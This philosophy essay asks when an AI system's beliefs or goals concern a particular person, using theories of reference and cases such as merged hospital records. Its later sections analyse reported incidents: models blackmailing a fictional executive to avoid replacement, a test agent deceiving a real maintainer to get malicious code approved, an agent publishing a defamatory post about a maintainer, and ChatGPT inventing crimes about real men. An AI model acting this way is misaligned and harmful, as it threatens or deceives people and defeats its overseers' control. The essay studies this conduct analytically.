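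The morning's instrumental goal is harder to detect. Until noon Ruiz is the patient at highest risk, so an agent with the general goal would do the same things for her whether or not it had also adopted a goal about her. If her bed became unavailable at ten, it would look for another one in either case. Evidence from inside the network, like the feature for "rabbit", might distinguish the two cases.

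## What to ascribe when there is no stable referent

Networks keep track of people unevenly, and someone could build a general denial on this. The argument from instability runs as follows:

1. A system has an attitude toward a particular person only if it has a state that stays with that person.
2. The system has no such state.
3. Therefore, it has no attitude toward any particular person.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

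### Testing the premises

Premise 1 has good support. In *Singular Representation*, Openshaw (2018) argues that to have a singular thought about something, a thinker must form a representation that "locks on" to it and provides a reliable way of forming true beliefs about it. If an agent's state for "Ana Ruiz" tracked different patients at different times, the beliefs it formed using that state would be true of Ruiz only by luck.

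But the state need not last long. A nurse who sees a stranger faint at a bus stop may want him to lie down, and she may help him and then forget him within the hour. Her desire was about that man in particular, although nothing in her mind stayed linked to him afterwards. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only if it requires the state to stay linked to the person for as long as the attitude lasts, and no longer.

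In *Singular Thought* (Crane and Azzouni, 2011), Tim Crane denies that a singular thought needs a real object. His example is the name "Vulcan", which the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier introduced in 1859 for a planet between Mercury and the Sun. There is no such planet, but astronomers who wondered whether Vulcan would appear that night were aiming at one particular object, just as they were when they thought about Neptune. For Crane, this aim makes a thought singular. He says their thoughts were about Vulcan but did not refer to it, because he reserves "refer" for relations to things that exist.

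This limits what the conclusion shows, because an agent with no attitude toward any real person might still have singular thoughts in Crane's sense. But it doesn't refute premise 1, since an attitude toward Ruiz has to relate the agent to a real woman.

Premise 2 is weaker. The usual evidence for it is that a network's representation of someone changes with the spelling of the name, the script or the conversation. That shows that no single state stays with the person in every context, but for premise 2 to be true, no context can contain a state that stays with the person for long enough. For example, the scheduling agent may build one state for Ruiz from her record on Tuesday and a different one on Wednesday. If its goal belongs to a single conversation, the state built in that conversation is enough.

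We therefore have to check premise 2 separately for each system, person and period. It is true of the agent and Ruiz at six in the morning, before the agent has read anything about her, but it may well be false by eight.

Even when both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't apply to de dicto attitudes. An agent can want whoever is at highest risk to go first without representing Ruiz, though it has to represent patients, risk and order of treatment. An agent that confused half the names on the ward could still have this goal and pursue it badly. To challenge the de dicto report, an auditor would need to find a different instability, such as "risk" standing for the score in one conversation and for the patient's actual danger in another.

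### Two women in one record

Suppose the hospital has two patients named Ana Ruiz. One is 67 and has heart failure, and the other is 31 and has a broken wrist. The agent has merged them into one patient in the notes it keeps between conversations. Of the 40 entries, 31 come from the older woman and nine from the younger. One of the nine describes a severe reaction to penicillin. The older woman has no allergies. The agent reports, "Ana Ruiz is allergic to penicillin."

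If the agent has a belief here, there are at least four views of whom it is about:

| View | Whom the belief is about | Whether it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of the information (Evans) | The older woman, if she is the main source | False |
| Partial reference (Field) | Partly each woman | Neither true nor false |
| No reference (Camp) | Neither woman | Neither true nor false |
| Notional object (Dennett) | A patient who exists only in the world as the agent takes it to be | No answer until we relate this patient to a real one |

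*The causal theory of names* (Evans, 1973) proposes that a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. The older woman is the source of more entries, but dominance, for Evans, depends on more than quantity. Information that covers many parts of someone's life can outweigh a mass of detail about one part, and the speaker's reason for being interested in the person also matters. If 25 of the older woman's entries are blood pressure readings, her lead counts for less. A pharmacist who opens the record only to check for allergies is interested in an entry that came from the younger woman.

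Evans also described a man whose identical twin secretly takes his place. At first, an acquaintance who doesn't notice the change still has beliefs about the original man, including the false belief that he is in the room. Much later, most of the acquaintance's information comes from the twin, so the beliefs are about the twin, and the acquaintance is wrong about when they first met. In between, neither man is the main source of the information, and the acquaintance has simply confused them. Evans's account therefore doesn't determine which woman a record is about when it draws equally on both.

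It also implies that a belief can come to be about someone else even if the relevant entry doesn't change. If 30 new entries about the younger woman arrive next week, 39 of the 70 will be about her. The report about penicillin might then change from false to true, even though the agent has learned nothing about anyone's allergies.

*On Causal Theories of Proper Names* (Yang 2017) raises a further difficulty, the qua-problem. The penicillin entry has many causes, including the younger woman, her immune system and the nurse who typed it, and a causal account has to explain why the woman counts as the source. In the hospital we can answer that the record is for patients, but then the record's purpose helps determine the reference, along with its causes.

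A theory of names may also explain less than we want about thoughts. Evans held that someone can easily learn to use a name to refer to its bearer, but must meet a higher standard to think about the bearer. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these views conflict if using a name to refer enables someone to think about its bearer. An auditor can't settle that dispute by counting entries in the agent's notes. Even if "Ana Ruiz" in those notes refers to the older woman, the agent might not meet Evans's standard for having a belief about her.

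**Partial reference.** Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) proposes that a term can refer partially to each of two things. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example was "mass" as Newtonian physicists used it. Relativity theory distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and on Field's view nothing determines which one the Newtonians meant. A sentence is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if false on both, and otherwise neither. Applying this rule to the merged record gives the following results.

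| Sentence | Of the older woman | Of the younger woman | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz is a patient here | True | True | True |
| Ana Ruiz is 67 | True | False | Neither |
| Ana Ruiz is allergic to penicillin | False | True | Neither |
| Ana Ruiz is 67 and allergic to penicillin | False | False | False |
| Ana Ruiz is 67 or allergic to penicillin | True | True | True |

The view handles the top and fourth rows well, since both women are patients and neither is a 67-year-old with the allergy. The bottom row is odder, because on this view an "or" sentence is true even though neither of its parts is.

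A more serious problem is that Field's view doesn't consider how much of the information comes from each source. If Ben Okafor's blood results end up in a long and otherwise accurate record of the older woman, we would normally say that her record contains a mistake, not that her name now partly refers to him. Field's view needs a threshold below which a stray source doesn't count, and any threshold will bring back Evans's difficulty of weighing sources against each other.

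**No reference.** Camp (2002) argues that confused thought is neither true nor false, though reasoning with it can still be valid or invalid. Camp also rejects the common assumption that confusion is a kind of ambiguity. If a nurse who knows both women says, "Ana Ruiz needs a blanket", a colleague can ask which one she means. The agent can't answer that question, because it treats the two women as one person.

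Suppose the older woman is due to receive penicillin at ten. The agent combines "Ana Ruiz is allergic to penicillin" with "Ana Ruiz is due to receive penicillin at ten" and infers that a patient with the allergy is about to receive the drug. The reasoning is fine, but the conclusion is false, and raising an alarm may delay treatment the older woman needs.

In *Précis of Confusion* (2007), Camp adds that a confused person's error is not a false de re belief. To believe of these two women that they are the same person, the agent would need some way of thinking of each woman, and its notes now contain nothing that stands for either one alone.

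Camp's view explains why choosing between the women seems arbitrary. But it implies that "Ana Ruiz is a patient here" is not true, even though it is true of both women. Like Field's view, it also needs a threshold, because nearly every long record contains other people's data.

**A notional object.** In *Beyond belief*, Dennett (1982) describes a thinker's psychology using a notional world, which is roughly the world as the thinker takes it to be. Its notional objects may or may not correspond to real things. In one example, someone drugs a man called Tom and moves him from a Shakey's pizza parlour in Costa Mesa to a very similar one in Westwood. Tom doesn't realise this, so he thinks of one restaurant when he has been in two.

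The agent's notional world contains one Ana Ruiz, who is 67 and has heart failure, a broken wrist and a penicillin allergy. This description predicts the agent's behaviour better than the other three. We can use it to predict that the agent will withhold penicillin from both women, and perhaps send the older one for an X-ray of a healthy wrist.

A description of the agent's notional world is much less useful for deciding whether the agent is right about anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* discusses the same problem for any content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. On one leading account, such content doesn't determine by itself whether a thought is true. It is also hard to put into words, since what ordinary words mean depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. If the older woman's family sues, the court will ask what the agent did to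 her, and the description can only help explain why the agent did it.

A notional description and a history of the entries are together enough to answer most practical questions about the merged record. We can use the description to predict what the agent will do, and the history to trace each piece of information to the woman it came from. They don't settle which woman the belief is about, and when the record is evenly mixed, there may be no fact about that.

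### Paderewski

People also mistake two individuals for one, or one for two. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) describes Peter, who hears of Paderewski, a famous pianist, and accepts the sentence "Paderewski had musical talent". Later, among different people, Peter hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski. He doubts that politicians are musical, concludes that two men share the name, and accepts "Paderewski had no musical talent" as a sentence about the politician. In fact, the pianist and the prime minister were the same man.

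The principle of Disquotation implies that Peter believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that he had none, yet Peter has made no error of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a converse principle that makes the difficulty worse. Under this principle, someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently refuses to accept a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Peter accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" in conversations about concerts and refuses it in conversations about politics. Anyone who applied both principles would contradict themselves, because they would have to report that Peter both believes and doesn't believe that Paderewski had musical talent.

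Having the same information about the pianist and the politician wouldn't guarantee that Peter recognised them as one man, as Kripke shows with the case of Pierre. Pierre grew up speaking only French and thinks of "Londres" as the capital of "Angleterre" and the home of "le Palais de Buckingham". He later learns English without translating it from French, and thinks of "London" as the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace. He can still take them for two cities if he thinks Angleterre and England are two countries, each with its own palace. Similarly, two hospital records that both mention "Dr Haddad, Ward 4" could refer to two Haddads on two different wards.

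Kripke concludes that our usual ways of reporting beliefs break down in such cases, and he doesn't choose among the possible reports. But few people would say that Peter has no beliefs about Paderewski. If a single split ruled out such beliefs, people would have far fewer beliefs about one another than we suppose. This counts against any version of premise 1 that requires a thinker to track a person perfectly.

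Someone could reply that AI systems are much worse at this than Peter. He has made one mistake, for an understandable reason, whereas some models fail to match two names for a person merely because of the script. This difference in how often mistakes happen and what causes them is one of degree, but it can still matter a great deal. If a system matched names to patients no better than chance, it would be pointless to say it had a confused belief about any of the patients.

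A second difference is that Peter keeps his beliefs about Paderewski for life, while an agent may lose everything about Ruiz when a conversation ends. Forgetting limits how long an attitude lasts, but it doesn't show that the attitude never existed. A man with severe amnesia can want the nurse beside him to stay, even though he will not remember her in ten minutes.

### What later evidence adds

If somebody showed Peter a photograph of the prime minister giving a recital, Peter would probably say, "So I was wrong about him", and combine what he knew of the pianist with what he knew of the politician. His willingness to treat the earlier belief as a mistake about the same man is evidence that both beliefs were about Paderewski all along.

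An auditor can look for the same thing in the scheduling agent. When a nurse discovers that Unknown Female 3 is Ana Ruiz, the agent should combine the two records, stop ranking her twice, and reconsider any decision it based on the 0.22 score. If it only changes the heading on the second record and still lists two patients, it has corrected a label rather than a belief about her. If it makes the full correction but ranks her twice again the next morning, the correction lasted only for that conversation.

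Merged records are harder to correct than split ones. The agent can join two records if it knows they belong to the same woman, but it can't divide the merged record without knowing where each of the 40 entries came from. A nurse working from memory may not be able to recover this. A system that logs the source of every note can easily, but a model that absorbed the information in training usually can't.

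Correcting the agent can also help decide between the views of the merged record. The auditor could tell the agent that there are two women named Ana Ruiz and ask which one it had been keeping notes on. If it chooses the older woman however the auditor phrases the correction, that supports Evans's verdict. If it chooses whichever woman the correction mentions first, its earlier state probably didn't favour either.

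The correction gives the agent new information, so the agent may first represent the two women separately while reading it. Sorting the entries perfectly afterwards would show that the agent can now have beliefs about each woman, but it would be much weaker evidence of whom the original report was about.

### A customer who does not exist

Two systems can also seem to have attitudes toward the same person when no such person exists. Peter Geach introduced this problem in 1967 and called it *intentional identity*. Van Rooij (2021) explains in *Intentional identity* that Geach's term covers attitudes with a common focus, whether or not anything real is at that focus. In the standard example, Hob believes that a witch made Bob's horse ill, and Nob believes that the same witch killed Cob's sow. There are no witches, and the animals fell ill from natural causes.

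Imagine an online shop with two agents, one for complaints and one for refunds. The complaints agent mistakes a software test for a message from a customer, and writes to the refunds agent, "A customer received a broken lamp." The refunds agent concludes that the customer wants his money back. An auditor then reports, "The complaints agent believes that a customer received a broken lamp, and the refunds agent believes that he wants a refund." This seems true, but it is surprisingly hard to say what "he" stands for. Let B₁ and B₂ stand for the beliefs of the complaints agent and the refunds agent. There are three obvious ways to write the report:

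- ∃x [Customer(x) ∧ B₁[Lamp(x)] ∧ B₂[Refund(x)]]. This requires a real customer, so it is false.
- B₁[∃x (Customer(x) ∧ Lamp(x))] ∧ B₂[Refund(x)]. The last x lies outside the reach of "∃x", so nothing determines what it stands for.
- B₁[∃x (Customer(x) ∧ Lamp(x) ∧ B₂[Refund(x)])]. This describes what the complaints agent believes about the refunds agent's beliefs, which the auditor did not mention.

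Graham Priest's solution is to let x range over things that don't exist. Esa Saarinen instead let it range over ways of thinking of an individual, but van Rooij objects that without some restriction this can't explain why the two beliefs have the same focus. Others have proposed that a causal chain must link the beliefs, as the complaints agent's message does in the shop. Van Rooij accepts that some convincing cases of common focus lack such a link, so the link can't be part of the definition, though it is still the obvious thing for an auditor to look for.

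Walter Edelberg noticed a further complication, which van Rooij presents through an example of Alexander Sandgren's about the witch hunters. In a version for the shop, both agents read a complaint and a hostile review, neither of which came from a real customer. The complaints agent thinks that two different customers wrote them. The refunds agent thinks that one customer wrote both. Compare these reports:

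- The complaints agent thinks that a customer wrote the complaint, and the refunds agent thinks that he wrote the review.
- The refunds agent thinks that a customer wrote the review, and the complaints agent thinks that he wrote the complaint.

The upper report sounds right and the lower one sounds wrong, although they seem to attribute the same pair of beliefs. A formula of the form "there is an x such that B₁[…x…] and B₂[…x…]" can't explain this, because the order of the two parts makes no difference to its truth. Van Rooij considers the suggestion that we normally use the description that introduces the customer to look for him in the other agent's beliefs. The lower report introduces him as the reviewer, and the complaints agent doesn't think the reviewer wrote the complaint.

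Agreement between agents is poor evidence that the person they agree about exists. Fifty agents could all focus on the customer with the broken lamp because they received the same message, even if there was no such customer. An auditor reading their logs has to trace the messages back to the first mention of the customer and check whether it referred to a real person.

### How to word the claim

An auditor usually has to report something before philosophers settle these disputes. A reasonable rule is to mention a particular person only as far as the evidence connects the belief or goal to that person. The table assumes there is already adequate evidence that the system has some belief or goal.

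| Wording | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever fits the description | "The agent wants whoever is at highest risk to be treated first." | The agent's behaviour follows the description when a different patient fits it. |
| The bearer of this name in this context | "In Tuesday's conversation, the agent wanted the patient listed as Ana Ruiz, record 4471, to be treated first." | The attitude is tied to that name or record throughout the conversation, and the record comes from one real patient. |
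| This person | "The agent wanted Ana Ruiz herself to be treated first." | The attitude also stays with her when her name, record number and score change, keeps her apart from namesakes, and responds correctly to new evidence about who she is. |

Each wording requires more evidence than the one before about whom the attitude concerns, but a later wording doesn't imply an earlier one, and more than one can be right. The claim should state the period it covers, since evidence from one conversation may not apply to the next.

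The middle wording needs care when the name has no bearer or has two. A report on the shop should refer to "the customer described in the agents' messages" and add that no such customer exists. Kripke's discussion of Pierre suggests a way to handle the merged record. He observes that no obvious paradox arises if we simply describe which sentences Pierre accepts and how he learned the names in them. The hospital's auditor can similarly write, "The agent has one record headed 'Ana Ruiz' for two women, and its entry about penicillin comes from the 31-year-old."

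## Applying the questions to reported cases

The hospital's auditor can change scores, names and records and then run the scheduling agent again. In most reported cases, we have only a transcript or a published text, and nobody has repeated the episode with a different person. We can still ask whether a real person is involved, what connects the system's words and states to that person, whether someone else in the same position would have received the same treatment, and how long any attitude lasted. To focus on those questions, we assume that the systems below have goals and beliefs of some kind.

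### Kyle, the invented executive

In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on 16 language models from several developers. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how each model worked as an email agent for a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive named Kyle planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Five leading models from five companies tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs.

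Kyle does not exist, so there is no real person the models wanted to threaten. One model's reasoning gave his full name as Kyle Johnson, but it wasn't about any real man with that name. The researchers had given the name to a character, much as Kripke's pet owner named an aardvark "Napoleon". The models' thoughts may still have aimed at one particular individual in Crane's sense, as astronomers' thoughts about Vulcan did.

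The study could still be indirect evidence about real people, if a real executive who planned to replace such a model would receive the same threat. The results give this some support, since no model resorted to blackmail in comparison runs with no threat of replacement, so there is no sign that the models disliked Kyle independently of his plan. However, Kyle both planned the replacement and had a secret. Researchers could separate these factors by changing the scenario so that the person having the affair is a colleague who had argued against the replacement. A model that then blackmailed the colleague, to make him put more pressure on Kyle, would be targeting whoever had a weakness.

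The threat may also reflect a character's goals rather than the model's own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems usually do in such stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This fits the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because the training might also have changed the model's own goals. The rates from 2025 are also a poor guide to newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero.

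Salib reports that models misbehaved less when they suspected the scenario was fake, and infers that they would be more likely to act maliciously in the real world. That inference is uncertain because nobody assigned the suspicion at random. Whatever led a model to question the scenario in some runs may also have made it more cautious.

At most, we can say that these models threatened the executive described in their emails to avoid being replaced, and would probably have threatened anyone else in his position who had a similar secret. This claim is about a role in a particular kind of scenario, so it doesn't show that the models had an attitude toward any actual person.

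### A maintainer in a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real people for fictional ones. Anthropic describes four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem in July 2026, although it had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who review proposed changes, and used invented identities to press one of them to approve the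 code. A maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

AISI can't yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. But even if the agent thought the maintainer was a fictional character, on most accounts of reference its thoughts would still be about the real maintainer, because its information came from that person's public activity and replies. Its belief would then be a false one about a real person. The models that blackmailed Kyle could not have made this mistake, because Kyle was not a real person.

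The agent would probably have treated another maintainer the same way. AISI explains the agent's behaviour as an attempt to complete its assigned task, and the maintainer mattered because maintainers can approve code. The security organisation Red Sky Alliance adds that the project's name happened to share a keyword with the fictional scenario. AISI's post doesn't mention this, but if Red Sky Alliance is right, the agent came to this project, and so to this person, largely by chance.

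The agent may still have had a goal about a particular person. Once it had chosen someone to persuade, it may well have wanted that person to approve the code. Similarly, a pickpocket intends to take one particular man's wallet, even though he would just as readily take the next man's and has nothing against either of them.

Three claims are easy to run together here:

- The system harmed a person, meaning that its behaviour left them worse off.
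- The system targeted a person, meaning that its plan included doing something to them.
- The system was hostile to a person, meaning that it wanted things to go badly for them, and not merely as a means to something else.

An agent can harm someone without targeting them. If the scheduling agent delays Ben Okafor's treatment because of an error in his score, it harms him but has no plan against him. In the AISI case, the agent targeted a maintainer, but AISI found no harm. The case isn't good evidence of hostility, because hostility should continue after a person stops being useful or in the way. On AISI's explanation, the agent would have lost interest in the maintainer once the code was approved and the task was complete. We can therefore say that the agent tried to deceive a particular maintainer as a means to an end, and targeted them because of their position.

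### The post about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, he closed a code change request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and insecurity. According to his account in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent had looked through his earlier contributions and searched the internet for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact.

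The post was clearly about Shambaugh. It gave his full name and his account name on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and it discussed a decision he had made. The harm also seems real. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, and he worried that an employer's AI system might find the post and repeat its accusations. But this harm is not evidence of hostility, because the post would have done the same damage if a program had inserted his name into a standard text.

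The angry wording is only weak evidence, since a model trained on human writing has learned what an indignant blog post looks like. It is also uncertain who was responsible for the attack. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it in advance. In a later post, which the AI Incident Database also reproduces, Shambaugh gave his own odds:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds |
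|---|---|
| The agent wrote the post without instruction or approval | 75% |
| The operator directed or approved the attack | 20% |
| A human wrote the post or prompted it in a chat, posing as an agent | 5% |

These estimates come from one person, the victim of the attack, but he supports them with evidence. For example, the agent's activity record shows that it published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. If the operator directed the attack, the hostility may have been the operator's. Even if the agent acted alone, a goal that lasted through the episode might not have belonged to any one model, because the operator had been switching between several.

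A file describing the agent's personality did stay in place, at least in outline. The published version contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when right, and not to let humans or other AI systems intimidate it, but it named no maintainer. In its post, the agent asked more generally whether "gatekeepers like Scott Shambaugh" should decide who contributes. This suggests that the agent might have treated another maintainer who closed the request similarly, basing its accusations on that maintainer's record instead.

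Shambaugh fitted more than one description that the agent might have cared about. Anthropic (2026) describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, in which case the target was whoever could reopen the request. But if the agent was retaliating, its target was the person who had closed it. If a colleague had taken over the request that evening, an agent trying to get its code accepted should have turned its attention to the colleague, while an agent that wanted revenge should have kept attacking Shambaugh.

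Even if the agent kept attacking Shambaugh, that would not show that its goal was about him rather than about whoever fitted a description such as "the person who closed the request". Shambaugh will always fit that description, whereas Ana Ruiz can stop being the patient at highest risk. A swap test therefore can't change who fits a description of a past action partway through. The test would have to restart the agent from its state before the decision and have another maintainer close the request, which can't be done reliably without complete logs.

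The agent's later behaviour is a rough substitute. According to Shambaugh, it published an apology, kept submitting code to other projects, and made no other attacks. This counts against lasting hostility toward him, especially since his decision had not changed. The absence of other attacks might also suggest that there was something special about Shambaugh, but we don't know how many other maintainers rejected its code in similar circumstances. The operator also says that he or she told the agent to "act more professional" after the criticism began, so its later behaviour came under different instructions.

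If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the agent briefly tried to discredit him in particular because of a decision he made as a maintainer. This claim is about a particular person, and it could be true even if the agent was ready to do the same to any of his colleagues.

### False statements about Holmen and Walters

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never been a public figure. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. But according to the complaint that the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed for him, the answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number and sex of his children.

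The name in ChatGPT's answer came from Holmen's own question, so on the causal-chain account it refers to him. It is much less clear that ChatGPT had a belief about him. The correct details may have come from training data about Holmen, or they may have been lucky guesses, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and many families have three children.

Someone with access to the same version of ChatGPT could have asked many times about Holmen and about other private Norwegians with equally rare names. If the answers had regularly included murders for many of these people, the likely explanation would be a general tendency to invent crimes for unfamiliar names. If they had done so only for Holmen, that would suggest a state tied at least to his name. The complaint reports only one answer, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

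The complaint doesn't need to establish a belief. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A story with Holmen's full name and home town identifies him, whatever state of the system produced it. The regulation also requires whoever controls the processing of personal data to take every reasonable step to keep the data accurate. noyb argues that OpenAI failed to do this and asks for an order to delete the output and adjust the model.

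noyb filed the complaint in March 2025 with the Norwegian data protection authority, and argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has nevertheless become the lead authority. noyb's case page, whose latest entry is from June 2025, lists the case as pending.

Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a journalist was researching a lawsuit against Washington State's attorney general when ChatGPT falsely told him that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters said in his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that the case ChatGPT described, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, did not exist.

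Under defamation law in English-speaking countries, a statement generally concerns whomever reasonable readers would take it to concern, even if the writer had no de re belief or intention about that person. In the English case *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper published a humorous story about the misbehaviour of a churchwarden it called Artemus Jones. The newspaper said it had invented the character, but a real barrister named Artemus Jones sued and won because people who knew him had taken the story to be about him. By the same reasoning, a court could find that ChatGPT's statement concerned Walters without deciding whether ChatGPT can think about anyone.

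Walters lost on other grounds. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia court granted summary judgment to OpenAI, deciding the case without a trial. It relied on ChatGPT's warnings that its output could be inaccurate and on the journalist's admission that he had not believed the accusation. The relevant belief was therefore the journalist's. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) indicates that OpenAI's conduct was also at issue, but that concerns the company's actions rather than its model's beliefs.

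A belief without a statement would not be enough for defamation either. Suppose probes found a stable state in a model that represented Holmen as a murderer, but the model never mentioned this to anyone. We would have better evidence than we do now that the model had a belief about him, but nobody would have read anything defamatory. The outcome of either kind of case therefore doesn't show whether the system believes something about the client. In both of these cases, the evidence supports only the claim that ChatGPT produced a false statement about a particular man.

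### An assistant that says it cares

Suppose Maria has talked to the same AI assistant almost every day for a year. It remembers her mother's illness and her dislike of mornings, and it often tells her, "I care about you." Here "you" refers to Maria, but the assistant might say the same sentence to any other user, and "you" would then refer to that user. The sentence is always about a particular person, even if the assistant's tendency to say it doesn't depend on who that person is.

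Philosophers of love have tried to explain why the people we love are not interchangeable. If a man loved his wife only for her wit and kindness, he would seem to have the same reason to love anyone equally witty and kind, and a reason to prefer someone wittier and kinder. Most people would doubt that he loved her.

David Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), bases his answer on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value. A person has dignity, and appreciating this value means seeing that it is inappropriate to compare the person with possible substitutes. For Velleman, love is a vivid awareness of this value that makes us drop our emotional defences against the person.

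In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny objects that everyone has the value Velleman describes, so it can't explain why we love some people and not others. Kolodny thinks our reason for loving someone is our relationship with them. If a stranger had all of a wife's qualities, those qualities alone would give the husband no reason to love the stranger in the same way, because he and the stranger have not shared a marriage.

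Velleman doesn't think love depends on a shared history, so an assistant's lack of memory would not by itself rule out love for Maria. Kolodny thinks love requires valuing a relationship that continues over time, which an assistant that started afresh in each conversation could hardly do. But both views require an attitude toward Maria that doesn't transfer to someone else merely because that person has the same qualities or takes her place.

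Suppose Maria's sister starts using the account. The table shows what we would expect if the assistant is concerned for whoever is using the account and what we would expect if it is concerned for Maria in particular.

| Change | Concern for the current user | Concern for Maria |
|---|---|---|
| The sister uses the account without saying so | Warm toward the sister | Warm toward the sister, whom it takes for Maria |
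| The sister explains who she is | Equally warm toward the sister, with no special interest in Maria | Continues to take Maria's interests into account, and may ask how she is |
| Maria opens a new account and shows the assistant her old conversations | No warmer than toward any other new user | Treats her as the person it already knew |

Researchers learn little from the sister's silent use of the account, since the assistant may not have noticed the change. They learn more from how the assistant responds to the truth, but it might ask after Maria out of politeness, or protect her secrets because its developers trained it to respect everyone's privacy. To control for this, researchers would have to compare its treatment of Maria with its treatment of other absent people whom users mention.

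Memory connects the assistant's words to Maria through information that came from her, and it can carry that information from one conversation to the next. It might also help the assistant notice that the sister writes differently. But keeping a record of someone is not the same as being concerned for them, since Maria's bank also keeps records about her.

Stored memory is also easy to separate from the person it describes. The personality file in the Shambaugh case stated that the agent would begin each session fresh, followed by the line "These files are your memory." If a company copied Maria's files into a stranger's account and replaced her name with his, the assistant would probably tell him that it remembered their year together. It would be wrong, because he and the assistant would have no shared history. Suppose the company then corrected the assistant. If it went on treating the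 stranger as its old friend, its apparent attachment would have transferred to him along with the files. If it stopped and asked what had happened to the woman they described, that would be some evidence of an attachment to Maria.

On its own, "I care about you" supports at most the claim that the assistant tends to promote the wellbeing of whoever is using it, and even that requires evidence from its behaviour. This kind of care can be valuable. A good nurse cares for whoever is on the ward, and patients don't usually object that she would have cared as much for someone else. But an assistant that runs only when someone writes to it would not notice if Maria stopped writing, so she may feel differently if she took the assistant to mean that it would miss her.
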